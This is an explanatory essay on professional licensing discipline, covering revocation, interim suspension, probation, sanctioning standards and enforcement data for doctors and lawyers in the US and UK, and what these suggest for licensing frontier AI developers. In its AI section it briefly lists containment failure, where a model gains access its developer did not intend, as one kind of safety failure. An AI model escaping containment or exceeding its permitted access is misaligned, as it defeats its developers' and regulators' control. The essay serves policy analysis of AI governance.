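# Revocation, probation and reinstatement as tools for governing AI developers

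## What a revocable licence is and who can take it away

A revocable licence is legal permission to do something otherwise forbidden. The board, court or tribunal that grants it, known as the licensing body, can narrow, suspend or remove it, and sometimes give it back. Doctors and lawyers hold licences as individuals, while banks and nuclear operators hold them as companies. Licensing bodies in medicine and law have used these powers on individual practitioners for generations. Governments might be able to do something similar with the companies that build the most capable AI systems, stopping a developer after a safety failure and letting it resume once it has fixed the fault. Whether they could depends a good deal on how the older arrangements work in practice.

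### Why a licence gives a continuing hold

Most legal sanctions respond to a particular past event. A fine punishes a breach, and the matter ends when the fine is paid. A lawsuit requires an injured person who is willing to sue, and it can at most lead to compensation. A criminal conviction requires proof of a defined offence, and the sentence eventually ends. None of these by itself settles whether the person should keep doing the work.

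A licensing body can demand information, attach conditions, and make the right to practise next year depend on conduct this year, because the work is unlawful without its permission. It keeps this power over practitioners for as long as they want to keep practising.

The different kinds of sanction overlap. US medical boards can impose fines, and a felony conviction can be grounds for discipline. But the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the umbrella body for those boards, distinguishes sharply between board action and malpractice claims in its guide *About Physician Discipline*. An insurer may settle a claim without consulting the doctor or establishing who was at fault, so a settlement is weak evidence of incompetence. A board order follows a complaint, an investigation and a hearing, and means the doctor broke the state's Medical Practice Act. Boards still use malpractice data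 as a lead, and some automatically open an investigation once a doctor exceeds a certain number of settlements.

A licensing body's power over a licence holder ends at the border of its territory. A US state medical board, for example, can act only on the licence it issued, and 24% of US physicians hold more than one, according to the *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024*. A physician who loses a licence in one state may therefore still have a valid one in another. The Federation of State Medical Boards runs an alert service that notifies other boards within 24 hours, but each board then has to start its own case.

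### Who decides

Doctors in the United States answer mainly to other doctors. They usually hold most of the seats on the 64 state medical boards (thirteen states run separate boards for MDs and for osteopathic physicians). The Arizona Medical Board, which oversees 32,435 licensees, has eight physicians and four public members, according to its *FY25 Annual Report* (2025). The argument for this design is that it takes a doctor to recognise bad medicine, while critics argue that doctors may sympathise too readily with colleagues and that knowing medicine is not the same as knowing how to regulate it.

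A court generally makes the final decision to revoke a lawyer's licence. The Illinois Supreme Court has exclusive jurisdiction over the admission and discipline of the state's lawyers, and its disciplinary agency, the ARDC, investigates grievances and sends the court recommendations. The Practice's *After the Complaint* (2026) describes how states differ in where they house the investigating office. Colorado's is part of the state supreme court, while Mississippi's belongs to the bar association, an arrangement that more than 20 states share. In Massachusetts, independent bodies under the highest court handle complaints, and a panel of two lawyers and one layperson hears each case.

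A California case illustrates how much the choice of decision-maker can matter. In 2016, prosecutors charged the lawyer Drexel Bradshaw with enriching himself from an elderly client's trust. One department of the State Bar Court recommended disbarment, and another cleared him of everything, then proposed a six-month suspension on reconsideration. The California Supreme Court disbarred him in July 2025, according to the State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The US Justice Department has also recently proposed to intervene in state bar proceedings, a plan that prompted The Practice's *Introducing the May/June 2026 Issue* (2026).

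In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the medical register and investigates doctors under the Medical Act 1983. After an investigation, two case examiners, one medically qualified and one lay, can close the case, issue a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor, or refer the case to the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service. The service, which operates separately from the GMC's investigations, decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired and what to do about it. Either side can appeal to the courts, so the GMC may challenge a decision it thinks too lenient. The GMC's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) describes this process.

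### The four basic outcomes

Names differ between professions and places, but licensing bodies mostly choose among four outcomes:

- A **reprimand** is a formal warning. The practitioner keeps an unrestricted licence, usually with a mark on the public record.
- **Probation** means continued practice under conditions, such as supervision or retraining, with a heavier sanction if the practitioner breaks them. UK tribunals impose "conditions", and the GMC can agree similar "undertakings" without a hearing.
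- **Suspension** stops practice for a set period, or until the practitioner has met some requirement.
- **Revocation** removes the licence. For lawyers the word is disbarment, and for UK doctors it is erasure, or striking off.

Each sanction reflects a different judgement about whether a person can practise safely, now or in future. A reprimand fits someone who is safe to practise now, and probation someone who is safe only within limits. Suspension fits someone who is not safe now but might become so. Revocation is for cases where the licensing body sees little prospect of that, though even revocation may not be permanent. WTOP's *What Does It Take for an Attorney to Be Disbarred?* (2024) quotes a lawyer who likens disbarment to a death penalty for a legal career, yet some disbarred lawyers do return.

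Many cases end outside these four. Washington State Bar News' *2025 Snapshot* (2026) explains that the state's disciplinary system can send a lawyer an advisory letter that never becomes public, or drop a minor case if the lawyer completes an agreed programme. In more serious cases, practitioners under investigation often give up their licences before anyone takes them. The Pennsylvania Department of State reported one revocation by the State Board of Medicine in 2025 and 28 voluntary surrenders, so counting only revocations would badly underestimate how many people left.

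### Protection and punishment

Licensing bodies describe their purpose as protecting the public. The Medical Board of California, in its *Annual Report 2024-2025*, describes its mission as protecting healthcare consumers and preventing harm. John Gleason, who ran Colorado's lawyer discipline office, described the purpose of lawyer discipline similarly to *The Practice*.

If the aim is protection, the main question is what the practitioner is likely to do next, so anything they have done to fix the problem since the misconduct counts for a lot. A UK tribunal can find a doctor's fitness impaired and still impose no sanction, typically because the doctor has already dealt with the problem and no risk remains. This happened once in 2025. For the same reason, a licensing body can restrict someone before it has decided the facts if waiting would put patients at risk, which would be much harder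 to defend if the aim were punishment.

The line between protecting the public and punishing the professional is less clear than the mission statements suggest. David Atkins, who defended lawyers in disciplinary cases for 35 years, told The Practice that deterrence is also part of the purpose, and the GMC lists public confidence alongside patient safety. A tribunal may suspend a doctor to maintain confidence in the profession even though that doctor is unlikely to offend again, and the suspension will feel like punishment to the doctor whatever the reason for it.

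The legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth argues, in a passage reprinted in The Practice, that medical discipline often fails to protect people because it leaves the worst practitioners in work and moves them towards the patients with the least choice.

### How often it happens

Licensing bodies receive many complaints and sanction few people. The most recent national count for US doctors is in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, which Oshel and Steinbrook wrote for the advocacy group Public Citizen using federal records. They found 1,196 serious actions in 2023, and an average of 0.81 a year per 1,000 doctors over 2021–2023. Serious actions include revocations, suspensions, restrictions and surrenders under investigation, but not reprimands or probation. Oshel and Steinbrook exclude probation because they regard most probation conditions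 as unenforceable.

Their total is probably somewhat low. It includes no serious actions by Pennsylvania's MD board in 2023, although the state's own table lists five revocations and 17 suspensions for that year. Some of those may concern other health workers the board licenses, but a gap in the federal data seems more likely than a year without a single serious case.

A full national breakdown for lawyers dates from 2018, when 45 states and the District of Columbia publicly disciplined 2,872 lawyers, or 0.23% of those with active licences, according to American Bar Association figures cited by the insurer Lawyers Mutual in *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*. The association estimated that fewer than 500 lawyers were disbarred in 2021, WTOP reports. The profession had 1.37 million members in 2025, according to Practice Source's *ABA Profile of the Legal Profession*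 (2025).

| Licence holders | Complaints or cases opened | Licence removed | Suspended | Probation or conditions | Warned or reprimanded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK doctors, 2025 | 13,465 | 48 | 68 | 67 | 121 | GMC |
| Pennsylvania Board of Medicine, 2025 | 3,678 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 38 | Pennsylvania Department of State |
| California lawyers, year to June 2025 | 21,205 | 69 | 58 | 11 | 16 | State Bar of California |
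| US lawyers, 2018 | 83,073 | 631 | 1,374 | 339 | 1,007 | Lawyers Mutual |

These figures work out at roughly 0.7 sanctions per 100 cases in California, a little over 2 for the UK and Pennsylvania doctors, and 3.5 disciplined lawyers per 100 complaints in the 2018 national data. The rates are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because a case opened in one year may end in another, some practitioners receive two sanctions at once, and California's total includes banks' automatic notices of overdrawn client accounts as well as complaints.

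Official summaries also need careful reading. The GMC's chief executive, Charlie Massey, said action was required for 3% of registered doctors in 2025. That matches the number of concerns the GMC assessed, about 33 per 1,000 doctors, and it closed nine in ten of those at the first stage. Fewer than one doctor in a thousand received a warning, restriction, suspension or erasure.

A low rate could mean that most complaints have little merit, or that licensing bodies are too lenient. Both are probably partly true. Many complaints to the GMC concern matters that an employer could handle better. But Ohio's board took serious action at almost eleven times the rate of neighbouring Indiana's, and differences in doctors' conduct are unlikely to fully explain that gap. In California the number of disciplined lawyers fell by a third in a year in which new cases rose 17%, while the prosecuting office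 was losing staff and diverting more minor cases. Discipline rates therefore reflect the licensing body's budget and willingness to act as much as the conduct of the people it licenses.

### From practitioners to AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and run errands online, so its developer cannot foresee every use customers will find for it.

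The term "safety failure" covers four kinds of event. A harmful release occurs when a developer releases a model that causes serious harm or makes it much easier for someone else to cause serious harm. A containment failure occurs when a model gets out of the environment meant to hold it, either because someone steals it or because it gains access its developer did not intend. A broken safety commitment occurs when a developer skips a test or safeguard it promised. False reporting occurs when a developer misleads a regulator about test results, incidents or what a model can do.

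Professional discipline is a better guide to dealing with false reporting by an AI developer than to judging whether the developer tested a new model well enough before release. Over 90% of the UK tribunal cases in 2025 involved misconduct, such as dishonesty, criminal convictions or both. Tribunals are used to dealing with people who lie to them, and would recognise false reporting by a developer. Whether testing was adequate is a technical judgement on which even specialists may disagree.

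Governments have already made AI companies withdraw products, as the United States did with two Anthropic models for under three weeks in June 2026. But most of the evidence on suspending, supervising and readmitting licence holders concerns individuals, whereas a few large companies would hold frontier AI licences. A doctor on probation can retrain, stop drinking or work under a supervisor. What reform means for a company is less clear, because the people responsible for a failure may have left while the pressures that led to it may remain. The record of companies that hold revocable licences in other industries is a closer guide.

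The number of licence holders matters too. The UK can strike off 48 doctors in a year and still have more than 400,000. Stopping one frontier developer would interrupt a service on which a great many customers rely, and both the licensing body and the developer would know that when the body made the threat. Judgement by peers would also be different, because a frontier developer's peers are its rivals, whereas Arizona can fill eight seats from a pool of thousands of doctors, few of whom compete with the one whose case they are hearing.

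## How a licence is suspended or revoked

Most disciplinary cases begin with a complaint. Members of the public raised 80% of the 13,465 concerns about UK doctors that the GMC assessed in 2025, while employers, who see far more of a doctor's work, raised 190. In the United States, up to 90% of complaints about doctors come from the public (McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues, 2023, *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*). Relying on complaints works badly when the customer is happy, so a doctor who sells opioid prescriptions for cash may never be reported.

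### From complaint to charge

The licensing body first screens complaints and closes most of them at this stage. The UK's General Medical Council opened 997 investigations in 2025. Investigators collect medical records, witness statements and expert reports, then show them to the doctor for comment. Case examiners decided 679 investigated cases that year, closing 309 with no action and sending 184 to a tribunal.

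Boards can miss serious complaints when they sort them. In 2010 an oncology nurse told Michigan's board that Farid Fata was giving patients chemotherapy they did not need. A year later she received a letter saying the state had found no wrongdoing. Fata kept practising for two more years, until his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit and federal authorities shut the practice down. McIntosh and colleagues, who recount the case, want boards to set up screening committees that include members of the public, and to adopt a rule that they always escalate certain allegations, such as sexual misconduct, for urgent review.

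Medical boards sometimes take no action even after another institution has. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians* (AbuDagga, Wolfe and colleagues, 2016) examined federal reports from 2003 to 2013 and found 253 doctors who had lost hospital privileges or had a malpractice payment made on their behalf because of sexual misconduct. Medical boards had not disciplined 70% of them for it. A malpractice payment may not follow an investigation, but a hospital that bars a doctor for more than 30 days has usually conducted one.

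Sawicki (2010), in *Character, Competence, and the Principles of Medical Discipline*, argues that US boards spend too much of their limited time on bad character outside the clinic. Her examples include a Nevada chiropractor disciplined after he fatally shoved a man at a car wash, and practitioners who had evaded tax or possessed marijuana. Boards may favour cases with a criminal conviction because the conduct is already proved, whereas incompetence takes expert witnesses to establish.

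### Stopping someone before the facts are decided

A licensing body can impose an interim suspension on a practitioner who may be too dangerous to leave at work during an investigation. US medical boards call this a summary suspension and can typically impose one when they find an imminent danger to public health or safety. Many state laws follow the 1961 Model State Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an agency suspend a licence in an emergency but requires it to start and finish the full proceedings promptly.

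The UK test is looser. An interim orders tribunal can restrict a doctor to protect patients, to protect the doctor, or to maintain public confidence. It usually sits in private and assesses risk without deciding whether the allegations are true. It must review its order regularly, typically every six months. Most interim orders restrict a doctor's work only partly, for example by banning unsupervised work. In 2025 these tribunals heard 350 new cases and imposed conditions in 229, suspended the doctor in 55 and made no order in 66.

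American boards seem to use their emergency power sparingly. AbuDagga and colleagues found an emergency suspension in 13.7% of licence reports involving sexual misconduct and 4.9% of other licence reports. These percentages cover only cases in which the board eventually took some action, so they aren't directly comparable with the UK figures.

Interim suspension hurts people who may turn out to be innocent, and American courts have therefore put limits on it. A professional licence counts as property under the US Constitution, so a state cannot take it away without due process, meaning fair notice and a fair chance to answer. How much process, and when, depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court said that courts should weigh:

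- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The government won. The evidence was mostly medical paperwork, which a hearing would have done little to test, and a claimant who won later would receive back payments. A suspended doctor usually has no equivalent of back payments, so a mistaken suspension is more serious. But if the suspension has to wait for a hearing, a patient may be injured in the meantime.

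*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) applied this reasoning to a licence. New York had suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, because the test gave it good grounds to think he was at fault, but that it then had to give him a prompt hearing and decision. State law set no date for the hearing and gave the racing board up to 30 days afterwards to decide, so Barchi could have served the whole suspension before the board ruled. The Court saw little reason for the state to delay once the suspension had begun, and thought the trainer had a strong interest in a quick decision.

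The meaning of "prompt" varies with the circumstances. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) the Court accepted that a suspended bank president might wait up to 90 days for a decision, partly because a grand jury had already found reason to charge him with a crime. A licensing body therefore has more time to decide when there is independent evidence of fault.

A frontier AI developer could credibly make Barchi's complaint. Models go out of date within months, so an interim stop as long as a typical medical investigation might cost the developer most of the model's value. A power to stop a developer quickly probably needs to come with a hearing within weeks and people ready to conduct it.

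### Settlement or hearing

American cases often end without a formal hearing. *An Empirically Based Structured Sanctioning System (2004)* examined 258 sanctions that Virginia's medical board imposed between 1996 and 2001. Most cases went to an informal hearing before three board members, and only about 12% went to a formal hearing before at least five. In one in five cases, the practitioner signed a consent order agreeing to the facts and the outcome.

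Both sides have reasons to settle. A formal hearing is expensive, the board members are mostly busy professionals giving up their own time, and the practitioner would rather avoid publicity. In 2004 the Texas board let Philip Leonard, a neurologist whom at least 17 patients accused of sexual misconduct, keep practising on condition that he had no contact with female patients for ten years. The board's former president said that it couldn't afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid a costly appeal. Leonard resumed treating women in 2014, a male patient complained about him in 2015, and he lost his licence in 2018.

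Settlement also affects what the public learns, because the practitioner's lawyer helps write the statement of facts. McIntosh and colleagues recommend that the full board approve any discipline a committee proposes, partly to prevent small groups from being too lenient and partly because a full board's action becomes public.

The UK also settles cases, but at an earlier stage. In 2025 the GMC's case examiners agreed undertakings with 60 doctors, issued 110 warnings and made 184 referrals to a tribunal, 13 of them because the doctor refused undertakings. A referral normally leads to a public hearing, where a lawyer for the GMC presents the case.

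### The UK's three questions

A UK medical tribunal takes three questions in order, hearing argument on each before it moves on.

1. What happened? The GMC has to prove disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that they are more likely than not.
2. Is the doctor unfit to practise now? The legal term is "impaired". The grounds are limited by statute and include misconduct, poor performance and a criminal conviction, as the General Medical Council's *Referral for a hearing at the MPTS* sets out. Retraining, treatment and an honest understanding of what went wrong all count in the doctor's favour here.
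3. What must follow? The tribunal can impose conditions, suspend the doctor for up to a year, or erase the doctor from the register. If it has found no impairment, the most it can do is issue a warning.

Katie McAllister's case shows how this works and where it can fail. In May 2015 she gave her own prescribed opioid painkiller and sedative to a friend who was nervous about getting a tattoo. The friend died that night of a suspected overdose. Police searching McAllister's home also found vials of midazolam, a sedative used in surgery, which she said she had brought home from work by accident. An interim order stopped her from practising. In 2017 a criminal court acquitted her of culpable homicide but convicted her of supplying and possessing controlled drugs.

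McAllister's first tribunal, in November 2017, believed her account of the vials and thought she understood how serious her actions were. It suspended her and left it to her to prove she was fit to return. The GMC then learned that she had left the drugs out for her friend with instructions to take them together and finish the wine in the fridge, and that she had supplied more painkillers at the tattoo parlour. The batch numbers on the vials also suggested that she had taken midazolam from work more than once.

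A second tribunal met in September 2020. On the first question, it found most of the new allegations proved. On the second, it looked at her whole history, including a drink-driving offence in 2019, and concluded that she was still unfit because she had neither accepted responsibility nor shown insight. On the third, it found five of the factors that point towards erasure in the official guidance, although one can be enough. It erased her in October 2020.

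The first tribunal followed an orderly procedure and still believed a false story. New evidence and the GMC's willingness to bring the case back corrected the mistake. The first tribunal's caution also helped, because a suspension that put the burden on McAllister did less damage than an early return to work would have.

McAllister's tribunal had a good deal of freedom in applying the guidance, but tribunals now have less. New guidance, which has applied to hearings since 24 November 2025 (General Medical Council, 2025), sorts cases into eight types and gives each a range of sanctions for lower, medium and higher risk to the public. For sexual misconduct, the law firm DAC Beachcroft gives the ranges as suspension of up to six months at the lower level, six to twelve months at the medium level, and anything from a twelve-month suspension to erasure at the higher level. The tribunal sets the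 level based on the seriousness of the proven facts, the doctor's circumstances and working environment, and the doctor's response to the allegations.

Tribunals may still go outside the range if they explain why. The barristers Gillespie and Rich (2025) had disagreed about the draft, but both cautiously support the final version, though Rich worries about how complicated it has become. They expect longer hearings and, at first, more appeals. Rich also points out that a tribunal cannot simply reprimand a doctor it finds impaired. For minor dishonesty, where the range is a suspension of up to three months, a tribunal might therefore have to impose a one-month suspension in place of a reprimand.

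### The American Bar Association's four factors

US courts and disciplinary bodies often consult the American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions*, which date from 1986. Under the standards, they choose a starting sanction based on which duty the lawyer broke, the lawyer's state of mind, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They then make the sanction more or less severe if there are aggravating or mitigating circumstances.

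Under the rules on clients' money, the penalty depends heavily on the lawyer's state of mind and could differ even when the same amount is missing. A lawyer who knowingly takes a client's property, causing actual or potential injury, generally faces disbarment. One who knew or should have known that they were handling it improperly faces suspension. A careless lawyer faces a reprimand, or a private admonition if the carelessness did little or no harm.

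The fourth factor covers circumstances that call for a harsher or lighter sanction. Earlier discipline, a selfish motive, a vulnerable victim and a refusal to admit wrongdoing count against the lawyer, while a clean record, prompt repayment, cooperation and remorse count in the lawyer's favour, as can delay in the proceedings. Some things count neither way, such as the client's decision to withdraw the complaint. This rule makes sense if discipline exists to protect future clients, because without it a lawyer could get a lighter sanction by paying the client to withdraw.

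The two methods will often give the same result. A lawyer who steals from clients faces a severe sanction under either. They differ most for someone who committed misconduct and has since changed. The American standards start from how culpable the person was at the time and treat remorse as a reason to reduce the sanction, whereas the UK tribunal asks whether the person is unfit today. The UK question looks easier to answer for a company, because an inspector can check whether its current safety procedures work, while deciding what a company "knew" means deciding whose knowledge counts.

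Virginia instead studied how its medical board had been deciding cases. The researchers used a statistical model to find which features of the 258 cases were associated with losing a licence. Doctors were more likely to lose their licence if a patient had died or the board had issued earlier orders against them, and less likely if they were in treatment or had a lawyer at the hearing. The model classified 88% of cases correctly, compared with 77% for guessing every time that the doctor would keep the licence.

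Board members then turned the results into a voluntary scoring sheet, leaving out factors they thought should not matter, including gender and the presence of a lawyer. The sheet should make decisions more consistent, but because it is based on past decisions, it will also preserve any leniency in them unless someone changes the scores.

### Appeals

The doctor, the GMC and the Professional Standards Authority can each appeal a UK tribunal's decision to the High Court. The Authority oversees the health regulators and reviews their panels' decisions. It brought nine appeals that complained of inadequate reasons in the second half of 2025, up from six in the first half. In the United States, a court can overturn a medical board's sanction as arbitrary but generally cannot impose a heavier one, so a board that fears being overturned has a reason to be lenient.

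Courts will look closely even at short suspensions. In May 2026 the High Court overturned the three-week suspension a tribunal had given Premila Thampi, a doctor, though it upheld the finding that her fitness was impaired (Kinnier, 2026). Capsticks' *Thampi v General Medical Council* (2026) concludes that a tribunal must consider how a suspension would actually affect the particular doctor, who might lose their job over even a nominally brief one.

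A UK suspension or erasure normally takes effect only after the time for appealing has passed or any appeal has ended, unless the tribunal orders it to start at once.

### How long it takes

The figures on delay are patchy, but most suggest that discipline is slow. A journalist found that Florida's medical board took 434 days on average to resolve a case. In Virginia, cases took an average of 11 months after reaching the board, not counting the earlier investigation. A law professor who read five years of New York disciplinary decisions about lawyers called the gap between discovery of misconduct and sanction "unconscionably long". These studies measure different periods, so they don't give a reliable figure for a typical case.

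Individual cases can be much slower. Tennessee's medical board took three years to act against a doctor whose prescribing had probably led to five overdose deaths in a single year, and who had a clean licence throughout. The Bradshaw case in California took nine years from charge to disbarment. McAllister's erasure came more than five years after her friend's death.

Some of this delay is deliberate. The GMC often waits for the police or a coroner to finish, unless it sees an immediate risk. A criminal court may establish facts that the GMC would otherwise have to prove. Boards are also slow because they are short of money and staff.

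Delay mainly burdens the practitioner if there is an interim order, and patients if there isn't. McAllister was off work soon after the death, so the burden of the slow proceedings fell largely on her, whereas in Tennessee it fell on patients. A suspended practitioner can go to court and demand a quick decision under *Barry v. Barchi*, but the future patients of an unsuspended one have no such remedy and generally don't know they need it.

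### Whether professionals go easy on each other

Discipline of American doctors may be slow and light because other doctors judge them. The legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth and a co-author tested this explanation by comparing Tennessee with the UK.

The UK once had a similar system. It changed after Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered hundreds of patients and stayed on the register until a court sentenced him. *A unique regulatory model for doctors* (Pearl, 2016) traces the present tribunal service to the fifth report of the public inquiry into the murders, in December 2004. Tribunals now normally have three members, including a doctor, a layperson and usually a lawyer in the chair. Members come from a pool of about 300 people, all paid and trained. Queensland made a comparable change for lawyers in 2004, moving discipline from the bar to an independent agency (The Practice, *Attorney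 Discipline*, 2026).

Allensworth and her co-author read 264 Tennessee disciplinary cases from 2016 to 2020 and 218 UK tribunal decisions from 2019 and 2020. They called a sanction severe if it stopped the doctor from practising. Sanctions were severe in 56% of the Tennessee cases and 88% of the UK cases, a difference far too large to be chance. For sexual misconduct the figures were 67% and 95%, and for fraud 63% and 89%. Tennessee was harsher only for doctors' own misuse of drugs or alcohol, but there were just 15 such cases in all, too few to support a conclusion. The two authors compared McAllister's erasure with the case of Michael Lapaglia, whom Tennessee let back into practice after two sets of drug convictions.

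The comparison depends on how the study matched two different lists of sanctions. It counted a Tennessee doctor who retired or surrendered a licence as equivalent to one erased from the UK register, and treated revocation and erasure alike, although American revocations are usually temporary. According to the study, both choices make Tennessee look tougher than it is, which would mean the true gap is wider.

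Another of the study's choices has the opposite effect, and it may matter more. The Tennessee cases include reprimands and agreed orders for less serious matters. In the UK, the GMC's case examiners resolve many such matters without a tribunal. UK tribunals suspended or erased 116 doctors in 2025, about 87% of those they sanctioned or warned, which is very close to the study's figure. Adding the case examiners' 110 warnings and 60 undertakings lowers the share suspended or erased to about 38%. That is well below Tennessee's 56% and almost the same as the study's 39% for the United States as a whole.

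This rough calculation from a single year suggests that much of the headline gap arises because the systems differ in which cases they settle and which they try. The figures for sexual misconduct rest on only 50 cases, but they are probably more reliable because the GMC generally treats such allegations as a matter for a tribunal.

Even a real difference in severity would not show that UK patients are safer. By the study's figures, the share of doctors facing serious action was about two and a half times as large in Tennessee as in the UK. Allensworth and her co-author reply that Tennessee probably has more misconduct, because American doctors can profit from selling prescriptions or doing needless surgery, and because of the opioid crisis. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. A proper test would follow patients and count both the harm done by doctors each system let back and the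 good lost by removing doctors who would have been safe.

Critics also say UK tribunals are too lenient, so taking judgement away from the profession has evidently not ended that complaint. The Royal College of Surgeons of England (2025) cites research in which tribunals gave a lighter sanction than the GMC had asked for in nearly one case in four.

### What raises discipline rates

The best statistical evidence on this comes from the United States. In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, Law and Hansen (2009) used data on 65 medical boards from four years between 1993 and 2003 to test whether discipline rose when a board gained staff, members or independence. They compared each board with itself over time so that permanent differences between states would not distort the result.

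State medical boards took an average of about seven disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors. Becoming independent of the rest of the state government was associated with 1.66 more actions, an increase of almost a quarter. An extra board member per 1,000 doctors was associated with 1.14 more, and an extra full-time employee with 0.28 more. The share of public members had no statistically significant effect.

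"Independence" here means independence from politicians, nearly the opposite of what Allensworth wants. If doctors had captured the boards, freeing a board from state oversight should have reduced discipline. Law and Hansen suggest that by the 1990s doctors had their own reasons to police each other, because insurers and malpractice lawyers were watching them and the profession's reputation was at risk.

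The results for independence and staffing only just met a lenient threshold for statistical significance. The number of board members had a clear effect on how often boards removed licences, but independence did not. The effect of public members is uncertain rather than zero. Raising their share by ten percentage points was associated with about half an extra action per 1,000 doctors, with a margin of error from roughly 0.6 fewer to 1.6 more. An older study, using data from 1960 to 1977, found that public members increased discipline, and McIntosh and colleagues also list the presence of public members among the features associated with severe sanctions.

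Allensworth and her co-author give two answers to Law and Hansen. First, Law and Hansen could not test the claim with the data they had. No board in the sample had a majority of public members, and most had between 10% and 30%, so the study only compared doctor-run boards with each other. Second, a few outsiders on such a board may learn to defer to the doctors. Law and Hansen had noticed the first problem and replied that boards usually seek near-unanimity, which would give even a minority some influence. But near-unanimity won't help much if the outsiders defer.

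The two sides also disagree less about money than they seem to. Licence fees fund most boards, and professionals on the board have an interest in keeping their own fees low. Self-regulation might therefore weaken discipline by leaving boards short of staff, which is consistent with everything Law and Hansen found.

Allensworth and her co-author propose replacing the boards' hearings with a single tribunal in each state for all professions. Each panel would have one lawyer, one layperson and one member of the relevant profession. They respond to the objection that outsiders lack expertise by arguing that most cases concern conduct such as trading drugs for sex, which people can judge without a medical degree.

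The UK's experience can't show how much the mix of tribunal members matters, because the reforms after Shipman brought in lay members and lawyers along with pay, training, detailed guidance and a body that can appeal against lenient decisions. Any of these might have made the difference. The case for giving a new licensing body enough people and money is therefore stronger than the case for any particular mix of members.

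## Probation: practising under conditions

Probation lets a practitioner keep working while somebody checks on them. Patients keep their doctor, the doctor keeps an income, and the licensing body avoids an expensive dispute over revocation. Probation depends on the licensing body being right about what caused the misconduct. If it is wrong, the public is at risk, usually without knowing it.

### How an order is built

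A board bases a probation order on its theory of what went wrong. In 1980 the American Medical Association published a scheme that gives four explanations for doctors' misconduct: the doctor is dated in knowledge, disabled by addiction, duped by patients, or dishonest. The first three suggest training or treatment as the remedy. The scheme was not based on research, but it still influences US medical boards and may make them too ready to see a problem as treatable.

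Lawyers who blame their misconduct on an addiction face a more demanding test. According to FindLaw's *Impaired Attorneys*, lawyers seeking a lighter sanction must produce medical evidence of the addiction, show that it caused the misconduct, and show a sustained recovery that has stopped the misconduct and made a repeat unlikely. Causation is probably the hardest part to prove, because a lawyer with an addiction may commit misconduct for unrelated reasons.

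The licensing body then picks conditions to fit the cause. The July 2019 minutes of the Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners include the case of Douglas Jones, a pain-clinic doctor. His care fell below standard for 21 of the 25 patients whose charts the state examined. The board gave him two years' probation and permanently banned him from working at pain clinics and, with listed exceptions, from prescribing controlled drugs. If he prescribed buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, he had to accept practice monitoring, in which an independent person would review his work.

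A colleague or a commercial firm can monitor a doctor on probation by reviewing patient charts, while a state physician health programme usually oversees addiction treatment and drug testing. In Tennessee, the Tennessee Medical Foundation runs that programme and can send the board's disciplinary coordinator a report every quarter. The doctor may have to pay for the monitoring. Probation often has a minimum length but no automatic end, so the doctor has to petition the board to end it and show compliance, sometimes in person.

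Probation conditions need a threat behind them. A licensing body can order a suspension and then stay it, so that it takes effect only if the practitioner breaks the conditions. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Adverse Actions Report* (2021) includes a doctor whose two-year suspension was stayed in this way. His conditions included executive coaching, a practice monitor, and a ban on working outside a hospital or group practice. A stay is attractive because the board has already settled the facts and the penalty, so there should be much less to argue about after a breach.

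The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which registers doctors to prescribe controlled drugs, made a similar arrangement with Michael Mena, a surgeon who had prescribed a sleeping pill to himself and his family. Mena signed a form surrendering his registration, and the DEA agreed to act on it only if he broke the limits it had set on his prescribing. His case appears in the minutes of the Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners' *Regular Board Meeting* (2021). At that meeting, the board separately put him on probation for at least five years.

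### What happens on breach

Without a stayed sanction, a board generally has to bring a new case to enforce its conditions. Tennessee's board does this, which makes it hard to agree entirely with Oshel and Steinbrook that most probation conditions are unenforceable. In 2019 it suspended Brooks Morelock, who had not paid about $3,000 in costs and penalties or shown that he had taken two courses the board ordered in 2017. He could return only after meeting the old conditions and undergoing an evaluation of his fitness to practise.

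The board acted more slowly against Valerie Augustus, who had used a riding crop or whip on mental health patients. In November 2018 it lifted her suspension and put her on probation for three years, with monthly supervision by a therapist and quarterly reports from the Tennessee Medical Foundation. She never signed a contract with the foundation, so it sent no reports. A missing report should be the easiest breach to notice, but the board did not suspend her again until July 2021, a few months before the probation was due to end.

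At that same July meeting, board members said they were worried that staff might not be monitoring orders closely enough, and asked for a new compliance report at every meeting. They also discussed writing the consequences of a breach into each order. Their lawyer advised against it because it would limit their freedom to judge each case separately. But a doctor who doesn't know the penalty for a breach may reasonably guess that it will be light.

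Carl Linblad's history would support such a guess. The Tennessee board disciplined him in 2014, and again in 2016 for failing to comply with the first order. In 2018 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit healthcare fraud. In 2019 the board suspended him for at least three months, followed by at least five more years of probation. One member, Neal Beckford, voted against this discipline as too lenient.

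### Retraining and practice monitoring

The largest study of whether any of these conditions works is about retraining. Arnhart, Wenghofer and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Discipline*, followed 4,061 US doctors for five years after their first disciplinary action, which took place between 2011 and 2015. Boards had required 1,449 of them (36%) to take remedial courses. Within the five years, 1,426 of all 4,061 doctors (35%) received another sanction.

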